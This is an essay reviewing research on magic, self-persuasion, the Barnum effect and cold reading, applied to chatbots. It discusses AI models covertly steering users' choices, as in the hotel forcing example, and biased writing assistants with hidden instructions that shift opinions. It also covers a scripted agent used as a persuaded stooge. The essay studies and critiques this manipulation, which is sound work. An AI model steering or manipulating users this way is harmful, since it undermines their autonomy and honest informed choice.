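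This evidence doesn't show that magicians' intuitions are worthless. Wincza and Kuhn tested only two card tricks, and even the onlookers were so engaged that there was little room for engagement to increase. But De Lucas and Duñabeitia reviewed the research and found no clear support for the view that magicians have privileged psychological knowledge. The saying that people are fooled best by the lies they tell themselves is a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence for them, especially since it concerns what happens in spectators' minds, where magicians get the least feedback.

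### Choices steered by AI assistants

*Would you be impressed* discusses forcing as one of several principles of magic that could apply to conversations with chatbots. In one example, a magician asks a spectator which colour is safe, red or black. The magician takes "safe" to mean safe from being thrown away if the spectator says red, and safe from being picked if the spectator says black. Either way, the magician discards the black cards.

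An AI assistant could do something similar when recommending a hotel. It could ask whether the user wants somewhere quiet or lively, then recommend the same hotel either way, mentioning the park to one user and the bars to another. The user's answer would change only the reasons given. An assistant could also influence the choice by describing one hotel more vividly than the rest, much as a magician shows one card for longer. This might happen without anyone planning it. It would then not be forcing in the magician's sense, but the user might find it just as hard to notice.

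The card experiments suggest that feeling free is not a reliable sign that an assistant hasn't steered a user's choice. They don't show how strongly an assistant can steer people who care about the result. Nobody has much reason to prefer one face-down card to another, and Pailhès and colleagues deliberately used holiday destinations that people liked about equally. Someone who hates noise can reject a hotel above a nightclub, however well the assistant describes it. Users can also ask for more options and compare them elsewhere.

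An outcome force is hard to notice because the spectator usually sees only one version of it. A chatbot user can check for one by starting a new conversation, deliberately giving the opposite answer and comparing the recommendations. Simply repeating the process may not be enough, since people who went through equivoque three times did not work out what was happening, even though the card ended up in the same position each time.

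## Does an argument persuade more when people produce it themselves?

People who explained why they preferred a photograph they had actually rejected were more likely to choose it later. Giving reasons can apparently change an attitude even when people have been tricked into defending a choice they didn't make. *Self-persuasion* is a change of attitude caused by arguments that the person produced. If it works better than ordinary persuasion, a chatbot might change more minds by asking users for their reasons than by giving them its own.

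### Arguing for a view one doesn't hold

Irving Janis and Bert King published the classic experiments in 1954 and 1956. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports that people who had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with moved towards that view. They moved further than people who only heard the speech or who read out a prepared one and concentrated on their delivery. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments, but Festinger and Carlsmith considered their evidence for this inconclusive.

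An improvised speech may also contain better arguments than a prepared one. *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change* (Greenwald, 1968) describes an experiment by Anthony Greenwald and Rosita Albert that dealt with this problem. About 180 students each wrote five arguments for either a general or a career-oriented college education. They then spent about as long studying five arguments for the opposite side, written by another student in the experiment. Because each set of arguments was written by one student and studied by another, the two kinds were equally good on average. Students ended up favouring the side they had argued for, and they remembered far more of their own arguments. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the two groups finished about 0.4 standard deviations apart, a modest difference.

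Greenwald generalised from results like this, proposing that a message persuades people through the thoughts they have in response, and that remembering the message matters little. In a study by his student Robert Love, 68 people read a message with three main arguments and wrote a one-sentence reaction to each. The more favourable their reactions, the more they agreed with the message afterwards, even allowing for their earlier opinions (the average correlation was .52). The number of arguments they remembered was almost unrelated to their agreement (.03). In another experiment, people read the same 12 arguments about foreign aid, six on each side, and some of them memorised only one side. They recalled about ten times as many arguments from that side as from the other, but this did not affect their opinions.

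The correlation of .52 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reactions may be a sign of persuasion rather than its cause. Someone who writes "good point" next to an argument has more or less reported being persuaded by it, and Greenwald himself suggested using such lists of thoughts to measure opinions. The experiment with Albert is better evidence because the students did not choose which side to argue for.

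The psychologist Elliot Aronson reviewed this line of research in 1999 and argued that self-persuasion is stronger and lasts longer than direct persuasion, because people believe the motive for changing came from within. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, gives three specific reasons. People correct less for bias in ideas they generated themselves, they don't feel that anyone is restricting their freedom, and they tend to pick the arguments they find most compelling. Spectators who handle Joshua Jay's deck likewise have no performer's claim to resist.

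Producing arguments on request should often make little difference to a careful reasoner. Suppose a student thinks career-oriented education is as likely to be better than the alternative as worse, and then finds five arguments for it because an experimenter asked for them. Finding them is hardly evidence, because the experimenter chose which side the student would look on. To use invented numbers, the student might have a 98 per cent chance of finding five arguments if career-oriented education is better and a 95 per cent chance if it is worse. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.03, which raises the probability that it is better from 50 per cent to just under 51. A strong argument that the student had never considered could justify a bigger change.

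### Why it might work

Psychologists have proposed several explanations of self-persuasion. Three of them make different predictions about when it should be strongest.

| Explanation | Why the attitude changes | When the change should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Biased search | The person looks in memory mainly for reasons on one side | When the person thinks up many good arguments |
| Dissonance | Saying something one doesn't believe is uncomfortable, and believing it removes the discomfort | When the person had little outside reason to say it |
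| Self-perception | The person infers a view from his or her own behaviour | When the person had no firm view to begin with |

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the dissonance explanation. Students at Stanford spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them either one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, all the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5. The average rating was −0.45 among those who had not told the lie and −0.05 among those paid twenty dollars, but 1.35 among those paid only one dollar.

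If thinking up arguments were all that mattered, a larger payment should not have reduced the effect, unless the better-paid students tried less hard. The result fits dissonance, but each group had only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith also excluded 11 others, mostly for being suspicious or not going along with the lie. Seven of the 11 came from the one-dollar group, and excluding the most resistant students may have raised that group's average.

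Self-perception theory explains the same result without assuming any discomfort. A student paid one dollar to praise the tasks may conclude that they must have been fairly enjoyable, since nobody would lie for so little, while a student paid twenty dollars can attribute the praise to the money. To separate the two theories, researchers would need to know whether people feel uncomfortable before their attitudes change, or whether the effect disappears in people who already know what they think.

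The three explanations don't easily account for the results of another experiment. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) told 50 students that they would have to write essays supporting either general or career-oriented education. Before writing anything, they judged whether ten statements about the issue were valid and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 20, where 20 was most favourable to career-oriented education. Among students who had initially preferred a general education, those who expected to argue for the other side averaged 10.15, compared with 6.87 for those who expected to defend their own. The difference was smaller among students who had initially preferred a career-oriented education (13.10 compared with 14.08).

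These students had not yet argued for anything, so the change can't have come from the arguments in an essay or from writing one. Some may have guessed what Greenwald wanted, although he had revised the instructions to make this less likely. He suggested that people judged the evidence more fairly when they expected to argue for the other side. Students who expected to defend their own view accepted the statements that supported it and rejected the rest, while those who expected to argue against it accepted about as many statements on each side. If he was right, self-persuasion sometimes works by removing a bias.

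*Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* later compared predictions from several theories and found little support for dissonance. *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* concludes that it is still unclear which process is responsible. The explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to a student who lies for a dollar and a student who sincerely tries to think of arguments.

### When it fails

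Self-persuasion has failed in some experiments and depended on the circumstances in others. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* found that improvising arguments was more persuasive than passive exposure to them only when the issue was important. In *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change*, people who improvised more while speaking against their own views did not change their attitudes more, which is evidence against Janis and King's explanation.

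*Train to sustain* cites research in which one or two arguments of their own persuaded people more than ten that somebody else provided, even though the ten were rated as better. This advantage shrank when people had to produce many arguments, perhaps because they ran out of good ones or took the difficulty of finding more as a sign that the case was weak.

*Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* reports that self-persuasion worked better after people had experienced a strong sense of control, whereas direct persuasion by an authority worked better after they had experienced a weak one. The content of the arguments also matters. *Vaccinating to Protect Others* compared two kinds of self-persuasion that led people to generate different arguments for vaccination, and found that one was more effective than the other. A persuader may therefore still guide people who produce their own arguments by choosing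 the question they answer.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Some writing assistants suggest how a sentence might continue as the user types. This is a borderline case of self-persuasion, because the program offers the words but the user decides whether to include them in their own text.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions,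 by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which left the assisted groups about 0.4 apart. That gap is about the same as the one between Greenwald and Albert's students, who had to think of all their arguments themselves.

The assistants changed what people wrote more than what they thought. The posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations, partly because some people accepted suggestions in order to finish quickly. But most participants did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant.

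Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who probably agreed with it already, 10 per cent noticed, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that co-writing "doesn’t really feel like I’m being persuaded", but like expressing his own thoughts with some help.

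Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information fully explains the effect. The posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas they should have become more one-sided as they went on if the suggestions had gradually convinced people. The researchers suggest that some users inferred their opinions from what they had written. The evidence for this is indirect. A post can lean one way from the start because the assistant suggested the first sentence, and the experiment had no group that read the same arguments without writing.

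*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, describes two further experiments with 2,582 people in all. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and warnings about possible bias did not meaningfully reduce it. People who are told that an assistant is biased may still not know which of their thoughts it has influenced.

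People's attitudes also shifted when they did not accept the suggested text. This is a problem for the idea that they inferred their opinions from their own posts, since those posts did not include the suggestions they rejected. They may still have put the suggested ideas into their own words, which would be closer to what Janis and King had in mind. Or they may just have found the suggested arguments convincing when they read them.

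### Do chatbots draw out arguments or supply them?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of the two possibilities, using political conversations in Britain. The most effective of its eight randomly assigned strategies was giving facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points out of 100 compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.34 points.

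The strategy closest to self-persuasion was *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader asks people about their own experiences and listens without judging before making a case. Human canvassers have used it successfully to reduce prejudice, but chatbots using it were significantly less persuasive than chatbots given the basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual user added less than half a point on average.

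Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across experimental conditions. However, the researchers did not vary the number of claims directly, and a chatbot that gives more facts may also sound more knowledgeable or answer objections better. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

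Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. Reading a message therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Users' own replies could account for at most the remaining third, and probably for less, because the chatbot could also make more claims in a nine-minute conversation and respond to the user's doubts.

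Chatbots persuaded people more by supplying information than by drawing them out, which suggests that getting users to produce arguments is not the main way chatbots persuade. The comparison is imperfect, because the chatbots may have been bad at deep canvassing and the paid participants may have had little to say about their own lives. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, and later ones may be better at deep canvassing.

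The results fit a weaker version of the account, in which users contribute by judging the claims. Greenwald argued that a message's effect depends on how people respond to it, which leaves room for messages that contain arguments. Users who are impressed by the number of facts also assume, without the chatbot saying so, that so many facts would be hard to find for a false position. But the researchers had told the chatbot which side to take, and it could have produced a long list for the other side too. The length of the list is therefore about as uninformative as the students' success in finding five arguments.

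### Belief after every message

Most persuasion studies measure people's views before and after a conversation. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues also measured them after every message from the chatbot. In most of the conversations, GPT-5 had four turns to argue against a person's view on a topic such as whether social media makes people stupid.

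The researchers sorted 84 people by how their beliefs had changed. Forty-four barely changed their beliefs. The other 40 shifted about eleven times as far on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The sorting method produces groups even if there are no distinct types, so people may fall along a continuous range from stubborn to easily persuaded.

The timing is more informative, because those who changed their minds did so mainly in response to the first few messages. If they were gradually persuading themselves, one would expect their beliefs to keep moving as they wrote more replies. This again suggests that the change came mostly from the chatbot's arguments, although a person can also think of supporting reasons while reading the first message. Users may have contributed to the partial return toward their original beliefs by thinking of counterarguments.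 Greenwald's theory allows for this, since people who answer a message with objections should become harder to persuade. However, Moore and colleagues did not record these thoughts, and answering the same question repeatedly may itself have made people more cautious.

The large differences between individuals suggest that what people bring to a conversation matters a great deal. Moore and colleagues also found that people shifted less when the chatbot appealed more to authority. The result was barely significant (p = .048) and came from only 32 people, but the researchers found a similar pattern in 750 debates from an earlier study.

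Getting people to reflect does not necessarily change what they do. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, invited Reddit users who had posted abusive comments to talk to a chatbot, and 893 took part. Some of the chatbots encouraged introspection, while others told stories or appealed to the community's norms. About 21 per cent of participants showed some self-reflection, and one approach reached 38 per cent. Yet none of the chatbots significantly reduced abusive behaviour over the following month. This is a reason not to expect much from a single reflective conversation, but it isn't evidence against self-persuasion in particular, because the other approaches failed too.

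### Watching someone else give in

People can also take their cue from someone who seems to be in the same position. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan talk to a chatbot that encouraged healthier eating. For three-quarters of them, a second AI agent called Yuu joined the conversation as another target of persuasion. Yuu expressed doubts at first. It started to agree in the third of five turns in two of the three groups that met it, and never agreed in the other.

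Participants' acceptance of the advice rose sharply in the turn when Yuu gave in, with no such jump when Yuu held out. Among participants whose Yuu had first made friendly small talk, attitudes moved 0.63 points further on a five-point scale, from before to after, when Yuu gave in than when Yuu stayed unconvinced.

It is doubtful, though, that adding a persuaded agent helped. Neither group with a persuaded Yuu changed significantly more than people who talked to the persuading chatbot alone. Based on the published differences, the group with small talk changed about 0.27 points more than those people, and the group without it changed about 0.16 points less. An unpersuaded Yuu significantly reduced the effect. In the first two turns, people with a doubting Yuu had been less accepting than people without one, so part of the jump was probably a recovery from the doubts Yuu had raised. The participants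 had also practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded, which may have drawn their attention to the moment Yuu changed its mind.

A planted volunteer in a magic show plays a similar part. The audience thinks the volunteer is one of them, so the volunteer's amazement seems like independent evidence that nothing suspicious happened. But the volunteer would act amazed either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reaction is not evidence at all. Yuu's agreement was equally uninformative, because the researchers had programmed Yuu to agree in the third turn regardless of how good the arguments were.

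A planted volunteer works only while people believe the volunteer is a real spectator, whereas the participants saw the name "Dialogue Agent 'Yuu'" on the screen. They may have known that Yuu was a program without realising that it had a script. A planted volunteer also usually vouches for a fact, such as that a box is empty, while Yuu only showed a change of attitude. The stooge who insisted that a key had kept bending is more like the volunteer, and had a much clearer effect on what people reported.

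### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Most of these experiments used chatbots instructed to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in chatbots' replies to ordinary requests for information or advice. They took questions from Reddit, had language models play the users, and checked the replies of five chatbots for 40 persuasive techniques. Of 7,657 replies, all but three contained at least one. The most common were appeals to logic, in 69 per cent of replies, and framing (presenting something in a particular light), in 34 per cent. Encouragement was much more common in conversations about mental health than in others.

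Only 63 per cent of the most popular human answers on Reddit contained any of the techniques, and 23 per cent appealed to logic. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. The chatbots were also more likely than people to invite reflection, so they sometimes draw out users' own reasons. Mostly, though, they supply reasons, as the persuasive chatbots in the political experiments did.

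The figure of nearly 100 per cent depends on a very broad definition of persuasion. If a chatbot explains why a bill is unusually high, that counts as an appeal to logic, and if it tells an anxious student to keep going, that counts as encouragement. Either response may be exactly what the user wanted. The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues is good evidence that chatbots routinely give reasons when nobody has asked to be persuaded, but its users were simulated, so it could not measure how often those reasons change people's minds.

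## How do people supply the meaning of vague statements?

People who hear a vague statement may have to decide for themselves what it refers to. "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" applies to almost everyone, but one person might think of a failed exam and another of a quarrel with a sister. *Personal validation* means accepting a general statement as accurate because you can relate it to yourself. Psychologists also call this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to have a little something for everybody.

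### One description for 39 students

A night-club graphologist offered to read the psychologist Bertram Forer's handwriting, arguing that graphology must be scientific because clients agreed with the results. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes an experiment that supports his claim.

Forer told an introductory psychology class about his questionnaire on hobbies, reading, secret hopes and similar topics, and the students asked to take it. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. All 39 sketches contained the same 13 statements, which Forer had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. He handed out the sketches on the day of a quiz so that he could seat the students two places apart without making them suspicious.

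On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the sketch 4.26 on average for how well it revealed their basic characteristics, and only five rated it below 4. They rated the questionnaire about as highly (4.31). They did not all accept every statement in the sketch, though. Thirty-eight of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect 5, but only two had marked all 13 statements as true, so at least 14 gave a perfect score while doubting or rejecting part of the description.

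Most of these students were probably right about themselves but mistaken about the questionnaire. A statement that 38 out of 39 people accept will seem true about 97 per cent of the time even if the questionnaire measures nothing. If a perfect questionnaire's statements seemed true 100 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.97, or about 1.03, so the statement should barely have changed the students' opinion of the questionnaire. A correct statement that fits only one person in a hundred could have had a ratio of up to 100.

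Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked the 32 students who were present to write down their ratings from memory. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, seven now put down a 4 and one a 3. Nobody put down a higher rating than before. Forer concluded that their memories had changed to protect their self-esteem. Some may also have remembered their original ratings but been too embarrassed to admit them.

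### What makes a description seem to fit

Forer told everyone that the sketch was personal, so his experiment cannot show how much that belief added to the ratings. Later researchers told some people that the same sketch was true of people in general. Hyman (1977) reports in *Cold Reading* that these people typically rated its fit between 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, while people who thought it had been written for them gave it about 4.5. In another experiment, people rated a supposed horoscope 3.2 when they were told it was generally true, and 3.76 when they had given the astrologer the year and month of their birth. Giving the exact day raised the rating further. People therefore think such statements fit them fairly well even when the statements are not presented as personal, and presenting them as personal adds roughly a point.

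*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a research review by Dickson and Kelly (1985), found that people accept favourable descriptions of themselves more readily than unfavourable ones. The status of the person giving the description mattered mainly when the description was unfavourable. Three studies compared descriptions attributed to a computer with descriptions attributed to a person, and none found a significant difference in acceptance.

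Dickson and Kelly object to calling people gullible for accepting statements that do fit them. In research by R. L. Greene, students rated a general description as accurate but did not think it described them as unique individuals. A later study by Harris and Greene found that students considered such statements more accurate, but less individual, than feedback from a real personality test. People can apparently distinguish accuracy from individuality when a researcher asks about it directly, which Forer did not do.

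People may not be able to recognise a description written about them. In a 1955 study by Sundberg, 44 students each received two personality sketches, one that experienced psychologists had based on the student's own test results and one fake. Twenty-six students chose the fake as the better description. Hyman takes this to mean that general statements are more persuasive than the best professional description, but if all 44 students had guessed at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29 per cent of the time. The safer conclusion is that the students could not tell which sketch was theirs.

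### How a cold reader works

In *cold reading*, a reader persuades a stranger that he knows all about the stranger's personality and problems. The term was fortune-tellers' slang by 1924, according to a source cited in Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, and refers to a customer who walks in "cold", or unknown to the reader. Deceptionary's *Cold Reading Resources* distinguishes cold reading from *warm reading*, which uses what the client says during the session, and *hot reading*, which uses information obtained beforehand, often in secret. Hyman uses "cold reading" more loosely, for a mixture of general statements, observation and feedback from the client.

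Hyman had practised the technique himself. As a teenager he read palms to earn money, and after a few years his clients' satisfaction convinced him that palmistry worked. A professional mentalist then suggested that he tell people the opposite of what their lines indicated. Hyman tried this on a few clients, and the readings were just as successful. The experiment was informal, but if the opposite reading fits equally well, the lines in the hand cannot explain the success.

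A psychic reader begins by seeming confident without making great claims. He may use a crystal ball or tarot cards, which give him time to think. He tells the client that the reading depends on their cooperation, because words are imprecise and the client must translate them into the terms of their own life. Hyman considers this the most important advice for a reader. If a statement seems wrong, the reader can blame the client's interpretation. When a statement fits, the client will later remember the specific event it brought to mind, not the reader's general words.

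The reader then makes general statements and watches for a reaction. He may phrase a statement as a question, which Hyman calls "fishing", and assert it if the client agrees. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reader whose client did 75 per cent of the talking and afterwards insisted that she had not said a word.

A short invented example shows how this works. Anna, who is 34, visits a reader who has never met her.

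| What the reader says | How Anna responds | What Anna adds |
|---|---|---|
| "You can talk to anyone, but some days you shut the door on the world." | She remembers dancing at a wedding in May and switching off her phone the next day. | Two events that make the sentence about her |
| "I'm sensing an older man. Is it something in the chest?" | "My grandfather. He had a heart attack." | Who the man was and what happened to him |
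| "Yes, his heart. He had more to tell you." | She remembers a call from him that she never returned. | The call, and a guess at what he wanted to say |
| "You keep putting off a decision." | "You mean the job in Leeds?" | The decision and the place |
| "Leeds worries you, but part of you has already packed." | She takes this as encouragement to go. | The advice |

The magician Rowland, in *The Full Facts Book of Cold Reading*, calls a statement like the first one a "rainbow ruse", because it credits the client with a trait and its opposite. The question about the chest is fishing. If Anna had not thought of her grandfather, the reader could have moved on to an uncle or a neighbour who smoked.

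Anna may tell a friend that the reader knew about her grandfather's heart attack and advised her to take the job in Leeds. But the reader mentioned the heart and Leeds only after Anna did, and never told her to take the job. Anna supplied the meaning herself and then forgot where it came from. Similarly, viewers of the bent key remembered the magician's claim but didn't remember hearing him make it.

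Readers do not always depend this much on the client. Hyman repeats a magician's story about a woman who came to a reader in the 1930s wearing expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader worked out that her husband had died recently, that she now had to support herself with a job that kept her on her feet, and that she wanted to know whether she could decently remarry. If the story is true, the reader produced most of the result through skilled observation and inference.

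Much of Hyman's account of live readings comes from such stories and from his own experience. He also describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel that isolates the client's contribution. People explained a serious personal problem to a counsellor in the next room and asked him yes-or-no questions about it. The answers followed a table of random numbers, yet the typical participant was sure that the counsellor had understood the problem and was giving sound advice. Hyman gives no figures. Some people may have benefited from thinking the problem through, but the answers contained no information about it.

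Hyman does not think a client has to be stupid to find meaning in a vague sentence. People understand any remark by combining it with what they know about the speaker and the situation, and a client does the same when looking for a sensible interpretation. The method may even work better on intelligent clients, because they can find more connections.

### Is a chatbot a cold reader?

Hyman called Doctor, a version of the 1960s program ELIZA, "a primitive cold reader" because it relied on stock phrases and gave users' own words back to them. In 2023 the software developer Baldur Bjarnason made a similar argument about chatbots based on large language models.

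In Bjarnason's account, people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to use chatbots and keep using them, just as believers are more likely to visit a psychic. Publicity leads them to expect intelligence, while warnings that the technology is still young let them excuse its mistakes. The user's prompt supplies the context, and the chatbot produces a statistically plausible reply. Users who want to see understanding in the reply find ways to relate it to their situation, and each further exchange makes them more convinced that the chatbot understands them.

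Bjarnason also suspected that training contributed to the problem. Developers had people rank chatbots' replies and trained the models to produce the kind of replies that ranked highly, which could favour text that merely sounded right. He thought the developers had done this by accident and had fooled themselves too. In *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, Marcus called the analysis "both damning and correct".

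The AI systems of 2026 have produced computer-checked proofs of major open problems, so Bjarnason's broader claim that the intelligence people see in chatbots exists only in their own minds is not true of these systems. A program called a proof checker tests every step of such a proof and rejects any argument with a gap, however impressive it sounds. Personal validation cannot explain why these proofs passed, because the checker has no personal experience to read into them.

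The proofs don't show whether a chatbot has a mind, or whether ordinary users judge its abilities well. A system can excel at mathematics and still give someone a personality reading that would suit anybody. So Bjarnason's narrower claim, that users overrate how well general statements fit them, could be true even though the broader one is false.

A reply from a chatbot is usually closer to a warm reading than a cold one, because most users describe their situation before the chatbot says anything about them. If the program also stores earlier conversations, its replies may resemble a hot reading, except that the user provided the information openly. A chatbot can do more than repeat this information. Someone who describes a quarrel with a landlord may get advice that would be useless to most other people, and would be right to consider it specific.

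### Predictions that ignored the person

Lee, Amores and colleagues ran the closest modern equivalent of Forer's experiment, described in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024). They told 238 people that they would receive personal predictions about their investing from astrology, personality psychology and AI. The participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test, and invested 10,000 virtual dollars in a ten-round game. None of this affected the predictions. All three supposed sources told half the participants that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and told the other half that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

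Lee and colleagues' statistical model estimates that a woman with a bachelor's degree who received the flattering version would rate the validity of the AI prediction at 5.10 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI. The unflattering version reduced the rating by 1.19 points, to about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale. Their conclusion that people generally found the predictions convincing therefore applies mainly to the flattering ones. As in the older studies of computer scoring, the AI label gave no clear advantage over a respectable human alternative.

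People who believed the astrology prediction also tended to believe the AI prediction. Each extra point of belief in astrology's prediction was associated with 0.31 extra points of belief in the AI's, after allowing for other differences between people. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that belief in AI can resemble superstition. But each person's three predictions made the same claim, so someone who really was a cautious investor had good reason to agree with all of them.

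The link with belief in the paranormal is harder to explain this way. On a questionnaire scored from 15 to 95, two people 40 points apart would differ by about 0.8 points in how valid they found the AI prediction. More analytical thinkers were not significantly more sceptical. However, people answered these questionnaires after rating the predictions, and doing the ratings first may have influenced their answers. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a longer account of the same experiment, adds that the statistical model left some correlation between successive measurements unexplained, which may make its results less reliable.

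### Fortune-telling with DeepSeek

Some people ask chatbots for readings of this kind. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from the social media platform Xiaohongshu about fortune-telling with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. They also interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. About 43 per cent of the posts and comments expressed belief in the readings, and 18 per cent expressed disbelief. The rest were neutral or unclear.

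Users often judged a reading by how well it matched their lives. One was impressed that the chatbot "even knew I transferred schools in fourth grade". Another user said her boyfriend, who drove a lot abroad, drew tarot cards and asked DeepSeek whether he had been caught breaking traffic rules. DeepSeek sometimes answered that the police might have seen him but were too lazy to give him a ticket. That answer fits any driver who doesn't get a ticket, whether or not he broke a rule.

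The percentages are a poor guide to people in general, because sceptics seldom join such discussions. Their absence supports Bjarnason's point that the audience selects itself. It also weakens the evidence that chatbots convince people, since many of these users may have believed in fortune-telling before they used a chatbot.

Some users checked the first answer by asking the same question in a new conversation or putting it to several models, and lost confidence when the answers differed. One complained of "three tries, three different answers". This is a sensible test, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Models can learn the same astrological rules from similar texts, so they may agree even if the rules predict nothing.

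Other users revised their prompts until they got a better result, which makes a striking match by chance more likely. If each reading has a 20 per cent chance of seeming uncannily accurate, the chance that at least one of five will is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A user who shares only the best reading will make the chatbot look much better than it is. Li and colleagues attribute the apparent accuracy largely to the Barnum effect, selective memory and selective reporting. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the readings fitted their recipients better than they fitted other people.

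### Really personal, or only apparently so

An answer feels personalised if the user can relate it to their own life, but it is truly personalised only if what the system knows about the user makes it suit them better than it suits other people. Giving different people different answers is not enough. A horoscope varies with the date of birth, but it is not truly personalised if it fits people born on other dates equally well.

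*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that actually used personal information. For five days, 992 people had a daily conversation about relationships with a chatbot. One version had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in, another had summaries of the user's earlier conversations, and a third had neither. Users of the first two versions felt that the chatbot knew them better and personalised its answers more, but they did not feel closer to it or find it more competent or useful. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose over the five days whether or not the chatbot was personalised.

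On the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised version of the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it appears to know someone too soon. But the version that used earlier conversations had none to use yet, so, at least in that group, its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference.

These results count against the assumption that people always value advice more when it feels personal. They don't show that the extra information was useless, because the third version could also respond to what users told it in that day's conversation. The experiment compared more personalisation with less, so it did not test whether people would have been just as satisfied with advice based on someone else's information.

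Researchers could test how much the belief that an answer is personal affects its rating by giving some users an answer based on a stranger's details and telling them it was based on their own. Users might, for example, rate their real answers 5.5 out of 7, a stranger's answers presented as theirs 5.2, and a stranger's answers presented as general advice 4.3. Using their real details would then add only 0.3 points, while believing the answer was personal would add 0.9. The experiment with mismatched explanations of AI predictions used a similar control, and those explanations also seemed to raise confidence.

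The borrowed answers should be as flattering as the real ones, since flattery raises ratings by itself. Researchers could also ask each user to pick out their own answer from five. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, so a higher success rate would show that the answers contained something users could recognise. Reversing a description, as Hyman did with his palm readings, is an easier test to pass, because the opposite of a true description will often include something plainly wrong.

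Lee and colleagues used only fictitious predictions, and Akbulut and colleagues did not show any participant an answer given to a stranger. Users can roughly test whether a chatbot's description of them would also convince other people by showing it to several friends, telling each friend that it is about him or her, and counting how many agree with it. At least a third of Forer's students asked for copies of the sketch so that they could play this trick on their friends.

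## Can people be deceived by something they know to be artificial?

People at a magic show know that the performer will deceive them, and most have paid to attend, whereas Forer's students did not know that they had all received the same sketch. Joshua Jay calls the audience's arrangement with the magician an implicit agreement, and says in the interview distributed by KQED that its beauty is that the deception is out in the open.

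Spectators agree to see something they cannot explain, but not to go home believing that the magician can read minds. Someone who watches a coin vanish may have a vivid impression that it has ceased to exist, even while knowing that the magician has it somewhere. That knowledge should stop the impression from becoming a belief.

Jay's experience suggests that telling people they saw a trick sometimes fails to stop them from believing it was real. Some spectators ask him for career advice after a trick, and he says that telling them it was only a trick seems to make them want to believe even more. He hears only from people who approach him, so he cannot say how common this is. Psychologists have tried to find out by telling audiences that an apparent psychic is really a magician.

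### Told that he is a magician

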